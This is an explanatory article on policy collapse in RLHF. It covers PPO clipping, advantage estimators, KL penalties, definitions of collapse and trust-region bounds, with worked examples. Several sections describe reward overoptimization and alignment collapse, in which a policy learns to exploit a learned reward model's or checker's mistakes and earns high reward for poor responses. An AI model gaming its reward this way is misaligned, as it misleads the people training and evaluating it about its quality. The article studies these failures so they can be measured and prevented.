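# Policy collapse in reinforcement learning from human feedback: what PPO clipping prevents and how stability is measured

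## How a language model is fine-tuned against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to give answers that people prefer. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score higher. The technique became widely known through ChatGPT. It usually works, but sometimes a model improves for hundreds of updates and then loses most of its ability within a few. Researchers call this failure policy collapse.

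A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is any rule that chooses actions. Here the policy is the language model and the actions are tokens.

The second model is the reward model, and its score is the learned reward. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, which documents an open-source training framework of that name, give the usual loss for a single human comparison:

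loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. A score of 3 therefore means little by itself, and the training loop has to set a zero point.

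### One iteration of training

Hu and colleagues report their settings for a run on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. With those numbers, one iteration of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most early RLHF, goes like this:

1. The trainer takes a snapshot of the policy, called the *old policy*. It draws prompts, samples 1,024 responses (*rollouts*), and stores the probability that the old policy gave to each token.
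2. The reward model scores each complete response with one number.
3. A *critic*, or value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The trainer combines these predictions with the rewards to get each token's *advantage*, meaning how much better things went than expected.
4. The trainer splits the rollouts into mini-batches of 128 and makes one gradient update on each, eight in all. The critic gets its own updates alongside.
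5. The trainer throws the rollouts away and returns to the first step with the updated policy.

One pass over the 80,000 prompts in that run would take about 78 iterations, or some 625 updates.

The fourth model is the *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning, which is used to measure the policy's total drift. Unlike the old policy, which changes with every iteration, the reference policy normally stays the same for the whole run. The reward model is also frozen, so only the policy and the critic learn.

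### The policy gradient

The aim is to raise the average reward. In principle that average is a sum over every possible response y of its probability π(y) times its reward R(y), which nobody can compute. The identity ∇π = π ∇ log π gets around this. It turns the gradient of the sum into an average over responses drawn from π itself, and a batch of rollouts is enough to estimate an average. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the estimate becomes

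∇J ≈ average over rollouts of Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

where J is the average reward, yₜ is the token at position t, sₜ is the prompt plus everything written before that token, and Aₜ is the advantage. The term ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the token more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters that way, and a negative one moves them the opposite way.

In a simple example, the vocabulary has three tokens and a response is one token long. The policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "no" 0.3 and "maybe" 0.2. Their rewards are 1, 2 and 1, so the expected reward is 1.3, and the advantage is +0.7 for "no" and −0.3 for the other two. The only parameters are the three logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. If the policy samples "no", ∇ log π is (−0.5, +0.7, −0.2). The entry for the sampled token is one minus its probability, and the entry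 for each of the others is minus its probability. Multiplying this gradient by the advantage of 0.7 and a learning rate of 0.1 gives logit changes of −0.035, +0.049 and −0.014. The new probabilities are 0.485, 0.317 and 0.198.

The example also shows why the formula uses advantages instead of raw rewards. A sampled "yes" has a reward of 1, so with raw rewards the update would make "yes" more likely, although it is worse than average. Over many samples, the larger updates towards "no" would outweigh this, but any single update would be noisy. Subtracting the expected reward removes much of that noise without biasing the result, because the ∇ log π terms average to zero under the policy. For the first logit, the average is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, prove the general case using the facts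 that probabilities always sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero.

The formula holds only for rollouts that came from the current policy. Such data are *on-policy*. Data from any other policy, including a slightly earlier version of the same model, are *off-policy*. In the Llama 2 run the first of the eight updates is on-policy and the other seven are not, even though the trainer uses each rollout only once. The standard correction multiplies each token's term by the *importance ratio*,

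ρₜ = π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_old(yₜ | sₜ)

After the update above, the ratio for "no" is 0.317 / 0.3, or about 1.06. The ratio gives more weight to tokens that have become more likely under the new policy and less weight to those that have become less likely. As the two policies diverge, the ratios become extreme and the estimate gets noisier, so PPO also clips the ratio's influence outside a narrow range around 1.

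### KL divergence and entropy

Two summary numbers come up constantly in work on stability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution p is from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

Let q be the original three-token policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and let p be a policy that has moved to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Then KL(p ‖ q) = 0.2 × log 0.4 + 0.6 × log 2 + 0 = 0.23, using natural logarithms. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, and it depends on their order, since KL(q ‖ p) is 0.25. After the single small update in the example above, the policy's divergence from its starting point was only about 0.0007.

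*Entropy*, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out one distribution is. It is 1.10 for three equally likely tokens, 1.03 for the original policy, and 0.11 for a nearly deterministic policy such as (0.98, 0.01, 0.01).

PPO-based RLHF includes the KL divergence from the reference policy in the reward. Every token receives −β log(π / π_ref), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. With p as the policy and q as the reference, a sampled "no" has a log-ratio of 0.69 and a sampled "yes" has −0.92. At β = 0.01, the value in OpenRLHF's example script for a 70-billion-parameter model, "no" loses 0.007 of reward and "yes" gains 0.009. The penalty matches the KL divergence only on average, so a single token can earn a bonus from it. Shen and colleagues note that the trainer computes these penalties once, when it collects the rollouts, and holds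 them fixed through all the updates that follow.

### Four ways to estimate the advantage

The main algorithms share the policy gradient and differ largely in how they estimate Aₜ. PPO uses the critic to compute an error at each token, δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where rₜ is the token's reward and V is the critic's prediction. Generalized advantage estimation adds up the errors from that token onwards with shrinking weights: Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + … At λ = 0 the estimate depends almost entirely on the critic, which reduces noise but makes the estimate subject to the critic's mistakes. At λ = 1 the estimate is the reward that actually followed, minus the critic's prediction.

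Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives 0.95 as a common default for λ. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested four values of λ on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a learned reward, and found that the reward fell steadily as λ went from 1 to 0. They argue that noise is a smaller problem for a pretrained model than for an agent learning from scratch, because the pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens.

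REINFORCE needs no critic. Ahmadian and colleagues treat the whole response as one action and subtract a simple baseline from its reward, such as the moving average of past rewards. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also samples a group, but it subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

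Because of that division, GRPO's advantages don't shrink when the differences between scores do. If four responses score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the first gets an advantage of 1.33 from RLOO and 1.63 from GRPO. If the differences are ten times smaller, with scores of 1.10, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95, RLOO's advantage drops to 0.13, while GRPO's stays at 1.63. If differences that small are only noise in the reward model, GRPO gives the noise as much weight as it gave the larger differences.

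| Method | Baseline for the advantage | Advantage differs by token | Importance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic's predictions | Yes | Yes, clipped |
| REINFORCE | For example, a moving average of rewards | No | No |
| RLOO | Mean of the other responses to the prompt | No | No |
| GRPO | Group mean, then division by the group's standard deviation | No | Yes, clipped |

The method of estimating advantages and the use of clipping can be chosen independently. Lambert points out that RLOO's advantages work with PPO's clipping, and GRPO's work without it. Comparing PPO with RLOO changes at least these two things at once, so a difference in stability alone is not enough to determine which one caused it.

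### Learning rate, Adam and updates per batch

Plain gradient descent takes a step equal to the gradient times the learning rate. Language-model training almost always uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which also shrinks the weights separately. *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes AdamW as the default, carried over into reinforcement learning essentially unchanged. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. The step is the learning rate times m / √v, with a tiny constant added to the denominator.

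The Adam optimizer cancels out the scale of the gradient, so multiplying every gradient by 100 leaves the steps unchanged. A parameter whose gradient keeps a steady sign and size moves by about one learning rate per update, and one whose gradient keeps flipping sign moves less. A larger batch makes the gradient less erratic because it averages over more rollouts. One learning rate is only an approximate limit, since with the default settings a parameter whose gradient was zero until the current update can move by about 3.2 learning rates. In *Adam*, Kingma and Ba (2014) compare the effect to a trust region around the current parameters, within which the gradient is still a usable guide. However, small changes to billions of parameters can still add up to a large change in the model's probabilities.

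Typical learning rates are very small. The Llama 2 run used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the policy and 9 × 10⁻⁶ for the critic. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, used 10⁻⁶ for the policy with AdamW and a batch size of 256. They then replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent and got similar results on mathematics problems, but the best learning rate was 0.1, a hundred thousand times higher. AdamW divides by √v, and gradients in this kind of training are tiny, so its effective multiplier on the raw gradient was mostly between 1 and 10. Judging how aggressive a run is therefore requires knowing the optimizer as well as the learning rate.

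The number of updates per batch of rollouts varies just as widely. Lambert notes that many language-model runs make a single update, which keeps the data on-policy. DAPO, a recipe for training reasoning models, makes 16. Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, used 4 for its models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and cut that to 1 at 405 billion to keep training stable. More updates get more learning out of each batch, which matters because generating rollouts is slow. Hu and colleagues found that it took up about 80% of training time in a 7-billion-parameter run. But the later updates use data from an older version of the policy. Systems that generate and train at the same time, on separate processors, also train on older data, even with one update per batch, because the policy has changed by the time a rollout arrives.

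### Learned and verifiable rewards

Much of the research on stability since 2025 uses *verifiable rewards* instead of a learned reward. A program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, or runs the model's code against tests, and typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. All four algorithms work with either kind of reward.

The policy gradient, the importance ratio, Adam's steps and the drift between old and current policy work the same way whether a neural network or a script computes the reward. Evidence about updates that move the policy too far should therefore carry over reasonably well from one setting to the other.

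A reward model is an approximation, so a policy can find responses that the reward model overrates. Lambert gives an example in which a length limit keeps cutting answers short, so the reward model has to score text unlike its training data and its scores become unpredictable. Mukherjee and colleagues credit verifiable rewards with easing this kind of problem, though a checker can also have loopholes. When every response in a GRPO group passes a checker, or every one fails, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This rarely happens with a reward model, which almost never gives exactly tied scores.

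KL penalties have become less common with the move to verifiable rewards, and Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models omit them. A run that collapsed under one of those recipes lacked a safeguard that most RLHF runs have.

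## What counts as collapse

A collapsed policy may write random tokens, give every prompt the same answer, stop answering, or produce fluent text that earns a high reward but has nothing to do with the question. These failures have different causes, and a safeguard against one can be useless against another. A single run can go through several of them, one after another.

### Where the term comes from

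The term "policy collapse" comes from experiments with simulated robots. *Overcoming Policy Collapse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 workshop paper by Dohare, Lan and Mahmood, showed that PPO's performance can deteriorate badly if training continues for long enough. Elsayed, Lan and colleagues reproduced the effect in four robot-control tasks with the same default settings in *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Over 30 million time steps, the average return rose and then fell, while the KL divergence between the current and old policies grew. They show only the tasks in which PPO collapsed, so the results can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

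Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) give a starker example in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, where they used PPO to train a simulated ant to walk on a floor with constant friction. Average return increased for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units went dormant during the run, and its weights kept growing. The researchers attribute the decline to a loss of plasticity, the ability to keep learning. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) also links collapse in PPO to the state of the network's internal representations.

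The Adam optimizer may also contribute to collapse. It keeps running averages of the gradients and of their squares, and by default the average of squares covers a much longer history. Because that average is in the denominator of the update, the step is too large when gradients grow suddenly and the average has not caught up. According to *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026), several reinforcement-learning studies have linked this mismatch to policy collapse, and making the two averages cover more similar lengths of history reduced some of the failures.

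Researchers who fine-tune language models use "collapse" for a faster failure. Their models start out competent and can fail within a few updates, whereas a robot policy starts from random weights and declines over millions of time steps. The difference may be smaller than it appears in the published curves, because the robot curves are averages over 30 runs. If each run drops abruptly but at a different time, the average still declines gradually.

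A second difference is that a walking robot's return directly measures how well it does the task, so a falling reward curve means falling performance. The learned reward in RLHF is only a proxy for quality, so a definition of collapse based on reward would miss a policy that gets worse while its reward goes up.

### How large and how lasting a drop

*Calibrated Partial Resets* (McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah, 2026) gives a definition precise enough for counting collapses, although it too concerns robot control. The researchers trained simulated ants with PPO for 400 million steps, changing the friction every 20 million. They counted a collapse whenever the return fell at least 8,000 below an earlier peak and stayed down for at least 4 million steps. These thresholds exclude brief drops and the smaller declines that ordinarily follow each change of friction.

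Such temporary drops are common. In a similar experiment by Dohare and colleagues, several methods lost performance at every friction change and then regained it. A sharp drop that recovers is not a collapse, but someone who stops a run right after the drop can't tell whether performance would have recovered.

The number of collapses counted depends on the threshold. When McCutcheon and colleagues lowered it to 4,000 points, plain Adam and every method that fully resets underused neurons each collapsed in more than 40% of runs. At 10,000, two of those reset methods never collapsed. But a run that never scores high can't fall 10,000 points, so a fixed threshold makes low-scoring methods look more stable than they are.

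For a language model, collapse can be defined using two scores: the run's best evaluation score so far, averaged over neighbouring checkpoints, and the score of a useless policy. A run collapses when its score drops below the midpoint of the two within a set number of updates and stays there for a set number of evaluations. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a useless policy scores 25%, so the threshold for a run that peaked at 65% is 45%. The researcher has to choose the numbers in this definition before seeing the runs, and has to score the policy with something other than the training reward, unless that reward reliably checks the answer.

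### Six failures

| Failure | Where it shows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy collapse | Evaluation score | The score quickly loses more than half of its lead over a useless policy, and stays down |
| Entropy collapse | Next-token probabilities | Entropy on a fixed set of prompts stays close to zero |
| Degenerate output | The text | Far more responses than under the reference policy repeat themselves, hit the length limit or stop after a few tokens |
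| Reward overoptimization | Learned reward against quality | The learned reward is higher than at an earlier checkpoint, but independent judges rate the responses lower |
| Vanishing gradient | Advantages | Nearly all groups of responses have tied rewards, so their advantages are zero |
| Value-model divergence | The critic's errors | The critic's explained variance stays below zero while its errors grow |

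Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the critic's errors to the variance of the actual returns. If the returns have a variance of 4, an error variance of 1 gives 0.75 and an error variance of 6 gives −0.5. In the second case, a constant guess would do better than the critic. Explained variance is a fairer test than the critic's raw loss, which also rises when the rewards become more spread out. It applies only to methods with a critic, such as PPO.

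Low entropy and zero advantages can both be signs of success. Suppose a question has two possible answers of one token each, and training raises the probability of the right one from 0.6 to 0.95. Entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.20 nats. If GRPO samples four responses per prompt and a program marks them right or wrong, the chance that all four get the same mark, which makes their advantages zero, rises from 16% to 81%. Most groups then provide no learning signal because the policy already answers the question correctly 95% of the time.

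If the policy had instead settled on the wrong answer with a probability of 0.95, both numbers would be the same, and only accuracy would distinguish the two cases. Falling entropy with rising accuracy may still cause trouble later if the policy stops exploring before it has solved the harder questions, but it is not policy collapse until performance falls.

### PPO runs that stopped answering

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) give an early account of collapse with a learned reward in an appendix to *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They were studying the loss of existing abilities during RLHF, so they needed PPO to work. They first trained the model on the preferred answers for one epoch, then ran PPO with a KL penalty, but runs still failed. The model would suddenly refuse to answer or stop mid-sentence. The average response got shorter and the reward dropped sharply.

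By the table's definitions, this is a policy collapse with degenerate output. It is not overoptimization, because the learned reward also fell.

They searched over learning rates, batch sizes and the number of passes over each batch. A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ gave the best balance of progress and stability, and a batch size of 512 was more stable than either 128 or 2,048. The KL coefficient β had a clearer effect across more than 20 runs. Between 0.3 and 0.05, a smaller coefficient led to a higher final reward, as expected from a weaker penalty. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it could benefit from the weaker penalty and ended up worse than at 0.05. Training only a small set of added low-rank parameters (LoRA) could sometimes beat full training because the fully trained model collapsed first.

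Lin and colleagues then found in several training records that the critic's loss rose significantly before or along with the collapse. A diverging critic could plausibly cause collapse, since bad value predictions produce bad advantage estimates. But the rise could equally be a symptom, because a critic also makes larger errors when the policy suddenly produces a kind of text the critic was not trained on. Raising, lowering and gradually changing the critic's learning rate brought no significant improvement.

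One remedy did help, which was to return to the policy from three iterations before the collapse, give it a newly initialized critic, and train only the critic for one iteration. The policy then reached a much higher reward, although training still collapsed easily after another 10 to 20 iterations. Because the restart replaced the critic and restored an earlier policy at the same time, it is unclear which of the two had caused the collapse.

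### Overoptimization without a crash

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the standard measurements of overoptimization. Having people judge every checkpoint would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, then trained the policy against a proxy. This let them track the gold and proxy scores as the policy moved away from its starting point.

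They measured that distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Under PPO, the gold score approximately followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy (this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient). The score rises at first, because most of what the proxy rewards really is better, and then falls as the policy finds the proxy's mistakes. With the round numbers α = 1 and β = 0.4, it peaks at a KL divergence of 20 and returns to its starting value at 148. The proxy's own score gives no warning of the turn.

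The decline in this example is spread over a sevenfold increase in KL divergence, so it is very different from a failure within a few updates. Larger proxy reward models allowed a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, so in that setting the penalty worked much like early stopping.

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) found that heavier optimization kept raising the reward model's score for summaries after human judges had begun to like them less. A run has overoptimized when people prefer an earlier checkpoint to a later one with a higher learned reward. Whether it has also collapsed depends on how much quality it lost and how fast, and a modest decline in people's preferences doesn't count as collapse.

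### A failure in two phases

Newer experiments suggest that overoptimization can be harsher than the 2022 curves show. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write research answers. A judge model checked each response against a rubric, a checklist for the prompt, and the reward was the share of items satisfied. This replaced the usual preference-trained reward model or program. In the "bootstrap" runs, the policy wrote the rubrics for its next stage of training. The paper recommends stopping after two or three stages, but a 30-billion-parameter model was trained for five as a stress test.

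| Stage | Average reward | Average score on three research benchmarks | Lowest entropy | Final entropy | Gradient norm late in the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 50.8 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 51.3 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 51.1 | 0.62 | 1.28 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 22.7 | 0.87 | 1.17 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.19 | None: unusable model | 0.69 | 1.27 | 0.004 |

By the fourth stage, the reward had nearly tripled and the benchmark average had fallen by more than half. The model still wrote grammatical text, but it was off-topic. This looks like overoptimization, but each stage used new rubrics, so part of the rise in reward may only reflect the policy learning to write checklists that were easy to satisfy.

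The fourth stage is also a hard case for the definition of policy collapse. Two of the benchmarks fell by 88%, from 42.1 to 5.1 and from 39.0 to 4.8. The third fell by only 19%, from 72.1 to 58.3, so an evaluation on that benchmark alone would have shown a decline but no collapse. Scores taken once per stage also can't show whether the drop was sudden.

The fifth stage, which started from this damaged model, failed in a different way. At step 20 of 70, one very large update made the policy loss spike to −0.37, more than twice its worst value in the fourth stage. The KL term peaked at 0.74, about nine times the fourth stage's maximum. From step 21 onwards, the policy loss was exactly zero because all four responses GRPO compared for each prompt earned the same reward, which made every advantage zero. The gradient norm fell from about 0.15 to about 0.003. Only the KL penalty still changed the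 policy, slowly pulling it back towards its reference, the fourth-stage model. Even a full return would have restored a policy that had already lost most of its skill.

Mei and colleagues explain the tied rewards by saying that the four responses had become nearly identical, but the entropy figures fit poorly with that. The fifth stage ended at an entropy of 1.27, almost the highest final value of the five, and a policy with that much randomness should write four different responses. Different responses can still get equal scores, which is enough to remove GRPO's gradient. In the fifth stage, 77% of scores were either 0 or at least 0.99, and since the average reward was 0.19, most of those must have been zeros. The 30-billion-parameter model also produced random tokens and stray Korean text, so the ties could have come from different pieces of gibberish that all scored zero.

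Entropy would generally have been a poor guide to collapse here. It was lowest, at 0.23, in the first stage, which produced a good model.

The sequence of events strongly suggests that the large update triggered the final failure, but this was a single run, and nobody repeated it with a smaller learning rate. The fourth-stage model was already so distorted that it might have failed anyway. A second series, with a 14-billion-parameter model, also got worse from the third stage onwards, but its reward fell along with its benchmark scores. Mei and colleagues attribute that decline to the smaller model's limited capacity. A falling benchmark score alone is therefore not enough to diagnose overoptimization.

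### Which failures an oversized update can cause

The six failures can occur separately because they involve different parts of the training loop. A policy can lose entropy while remaining accurate, or start to write random text, which lowers its accuracy but not its entropy. It can also write fluent, varied responses that score well only on the reward model. The critic's predictions are separate from the policy and can be wrong for a while before they visibly harm it.

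An oversized update can cause most of these failures. It can directly ruin the policy's performance, drive its entropy to zero or make its text degenerate. Other failures appear in the next batch of rollouts. If all the new responses are equally bad, their rewards tie and the gradient vanishes. If the responses are unlike anything in the critic's training data, its predictions fail. The vanished gradient matters most for whether the run recovers. A policy can recover from a bad update if its rewards still vary, but if every response scores zero, it has no better response to learn from.

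Overoptimization is the exception because it requires the learned reward to keep rising, and an overly large update usually lowers that reward. Many small, stable updates toward the reward model's mistakes are enough to cause it. A method that limits the size of each update can therefore make a run more stable without improving the final model. Overoptimization also includes what *Secrets of RLHF* (2023) calls pattern collapse, in which the policy settles into a style that the reward model overrates.

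### Alignment collapse

All of this assumes that the reward model stays fixed. In iterative RLHF, developers periodically retrain it on comparisons that include the current policy's responses, partly in order to correct the mistakes that the policy has begun to exploit. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe how this can backfire. The policy finds responses that the reward model overrates, those responses fill the next round of training data, and the retrained reward model ends up with the same errors or worse ones. They call the result alignment collapse. (An earlier paper had used the name for a different failure, in ordinary fine-tuning.)

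Their explanation is that the policy gradient leaves something out. Each response affects the policy's reward today and also changes the reward model that will score the policy tomorrow. An optimizer that took both effects into account would maximize the current reward plus a correction. In a simplified form, for a reward model that learns by squared error, the correction for a response y is

−( r(y) − U(y) ) ‖∇r(y)‖²

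Here r is the learned reward, U is the true value of the response y, and the last factor measures how strongly y's score depends on the reward model's parameters. The term gives overrated responses a deduction and underrated ones a bonus. PPO and REINFORCE treat the reward model as fixed and omit this term.

One objection is that if people label the new responses honestly, retraining should teach the reward model that the overrated ones are bad, and the loop should correct itself. Small-scale experiments by Gauthier and colleagues partly support this. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values, and a larger reward model made standard iterative RLHF substantially better.

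The language-model test used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with another copy of the model in place of human annotators. At each step, the policy wrote eight responses and trained on the one with the best score, instead of using PPO. After 500 steps, a judge model compared the results on 817 questions. The corrected version won 440 comparisons and lost 256 against the standard version, but it needs the annotator's preferences while it selects responses. A more practical variant, which estimates the reward model's errors from how its scores change between retrainings, won 242 and lost 201. These comparisons show that the correction helps, but not that the standard policy ended up worse than it started.

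Alignment collapse is closest to reward overoptimization, since both involve a high learned reward for poor responses. In alignment collapse, however, the reward model is retrained along the way. Scores from before and after a retraining are not on the same scale, so a rising reward curve is even weaker evidence of improvement than usual, and only a judge outside the training loop can reveal the decline. The self-written rubrics of Mei and colleagues form a similar loop, in which the policy shapes its own future reward. Alignment collapse can happen without any update being too large, because each policy can stay close to the one before it while the policy and the reward model drift away from human preferences together.

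## Why one update can ruin a policy

In reinforcement learning, a bad update also worsens the data for the next one, because the policy is trained on responses it generates. The next batch consists of bad responses and may not contain any good ones. In supervised learning, an image classifier that has taken a bad step is still trained on the same photographs and labels, so the next gradient points back towards the right answers.

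Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a bad update has cut the probability p of the right one from 0.5 to 0.001. In supervised training on the right answer, the gradient on that answer's logit has size 1 − p, or 0.999, which is close to its maximum. The gradient of the expected reward is p(1 − p), which has dropped from 0.25 to 0.001. Adam can scale up a small gradient, but it can't make up for missing samples. Only about one rollout in a thousand contains the right answer, so a GRPO group of eight has a 0.8% chance of including one. In the other groups, a pass-or-fail reward produces no reward gradient, and a learned reward only distinguishes among bad responses.

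A policy can be slow to move away from a mediocre action even in a tiny problem. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) includes a test with seven states, built so that the policy first settles on a mediocre action and must later switch to a better one. The ordinary policy gradient with a softmax policy took very long to switch, while three other update rules switched much sooner, so the delay comes partly from the policy gradient itself.

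### From the true reward to the surrogate

Following the gradient can lower the reward because the gradient describes only the policy's immediate surroundings. An exact formula for the effect of a larger change shows what goes wrong. Let π_old be the old policy and π the new one. Let V(s) be the expected reward if the old policy finishes the response from the text s. The old policy's true advantage for a token is the change in V when that token is added:

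A_old(sₜ, yₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Over a whole response these differences telescope. The last V is the reward the response actually earned, the first is what the old policy expected to earn from the prompt, and everything in between cancels. Averaging over responses from the new policy gives the *performance difference identity*:

J(π) = J(π_old) + average over responses from π of Σₜ A_old(sₜ, yₜ)

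*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) credits the identity to a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford. The identity is exact for any two policies, but using it requires responses from the new policy, and the trainer has only responses from the old one.

The way around this is an approximation. The trainer keeps the old policy's partial responses and uses the importance ratio ρₜ to correct only the choice of the next token. The result is the *surrogate objective*:

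L(π) = J(π_old) + average over responses from π_old of Σₜ ρₜ A_old(sₜ, yₜ)

L does not account for the new policy also reaching different partial responses. When π equals π_old, L and J have the same value and gradient, so a sufficiently small step that raises L also raises J. The matching gradients do not determine how small the step has to be.

A toy example shows how L fails. A response has two tokens, and at each position the policy writes an emoji with probability p and a plain word otherwise. The reward is 0.5 for no emoji, 1 for exactly one and 0 for two. The true average reward is 0.5 + p − 1.5p². The old policy has p = 0.1.

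| Emoji probability of the new policy | Surrogate L | True reward J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (no change) | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| 0.20 | 0.655 | 0.640 |
| 0.33 | 0.748 | 0.667 |
| 0.50 | 0.865 | 0.625 |
| 0.90 | 1.145 | 0.185 |

Under the old policy, the other token is a plain word 90% of the time, so adding an emoji nearly always seems to help. The surrogate still uses that 90% figure even when the new policy usually puts a second emoji there. At p = 0.9, it predicts an average reward of 1.145, although no response can earn more than 1 and the true average has fallen by two thirds.

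*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact error for language models. Each token contributes (ρₜ − 1) × (1 − the product of all later ratios), weighted by the reward. A token contributes only when both factors are nonzero, so the error comes from a change at one token combining with changes at later tokens. It therefore grows roughly with the square of the step. In the emoji example, raising the step from 0.1 to 0.8 makes the error 64 times larger, from 0.015 to 0.96.

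*Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) looked for such drops in classic reinforcement-learning tasks, including simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers estimated the policy gradient from a million environment steps, moved the parameters along it, and measured the return. In many tasks the return held steady or rose for a short distance and then fell sharply. The gradient estimates were precise, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the drops. A2C, a policy-gradient method without clipping, often made updates that led to these drops, while PPO avoided them. The researchers acknowledge that how steep a drop looks depends on the scale of the plot, and their networks were far smaller than a language model.

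### The guarantee and its price

Schulman and colleagues put a limit on the surrogate's error. Imagine that the old and new policies draw from the same random numbers, arranged so that they choose the same action as often as possible. The chance that they disagree in a given state is the *total variation distance* between their distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Let α be its largest value in any state. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement but not for any that follow, so the error is on the order of α². Since α² is never larger than the KL divergence, they arrive at

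J(π) ≥ L(π) − C · KL_max, where C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

KL_max is the largest value of KL(π_old ‖ π) in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage. The discount factor γ, which is just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A trainer who knew the advantages exactly and maximized the right-hand side at every iteration would never make the policy worse.

The bound is hard to use because C is so large. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600. The surrogate's predicted gain is at most 2αε / (1 − γ), or 200α, and the penalty is at least 39,600α², so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if α is below about 0.005. This means the KL divergence must stay below about 0.000026 in every state. The experiments in "Trust Region Policy Optimization" used the same γ and allowed an average KL divergence of 0.01, roughly 400 times more.

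Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the practical algorithm in the same paper, therefore gives up the strict guarantee. It maximizes L subject to a fixed limit on the KL divergence, averaged over the states that the old policy visited. This limit defines the *trust region*. On a simple pole-balancing task, where it was also feasible to enforce the limit in every state, the stricter version learned somewhat more slowly and otherwise performed similarly. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later supplied a guarantee for the averaged constraint, but that guarantee only limits how much worse a step can make the policy.

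The original formula gives no usable bound for language models, because RLHF normally uses no discount, and C is infinite at γ = 1. Qi and colleagues replace the penalty with 2ξT(T − 1)α², where T is the maximum response length and ξ is the largest absolute reward. In the emoji example, this penalty is 4α², while the true error is 1.5α². The bound is conservative but useful, since maximizing it would move p from 0.1 to about 0.19, part of the way to the best value of 0.33.

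The bound stops being useful for long responses. The surrogate's predicted gain is at most 2ξTα, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if α is below 1 / (T − 1). For a response of 4,096 tokens, this means no next-token distribution may shift by more than about 0.00024. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate that at this length, with a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001 per token, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677 when the largest possible reward is 1.

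The paper also derives tighter bounds. One grows with T^1.5 instead of T², which lowers the bound on the error to 35. The tightest is 4.1, but it also assumes that the two policies' distributions over whole responses are very close. All of these bounds still exceed the maximum reward. For the T^1.5 bound to fall below 1, the divergence would have to be under about 0.000003 per token.

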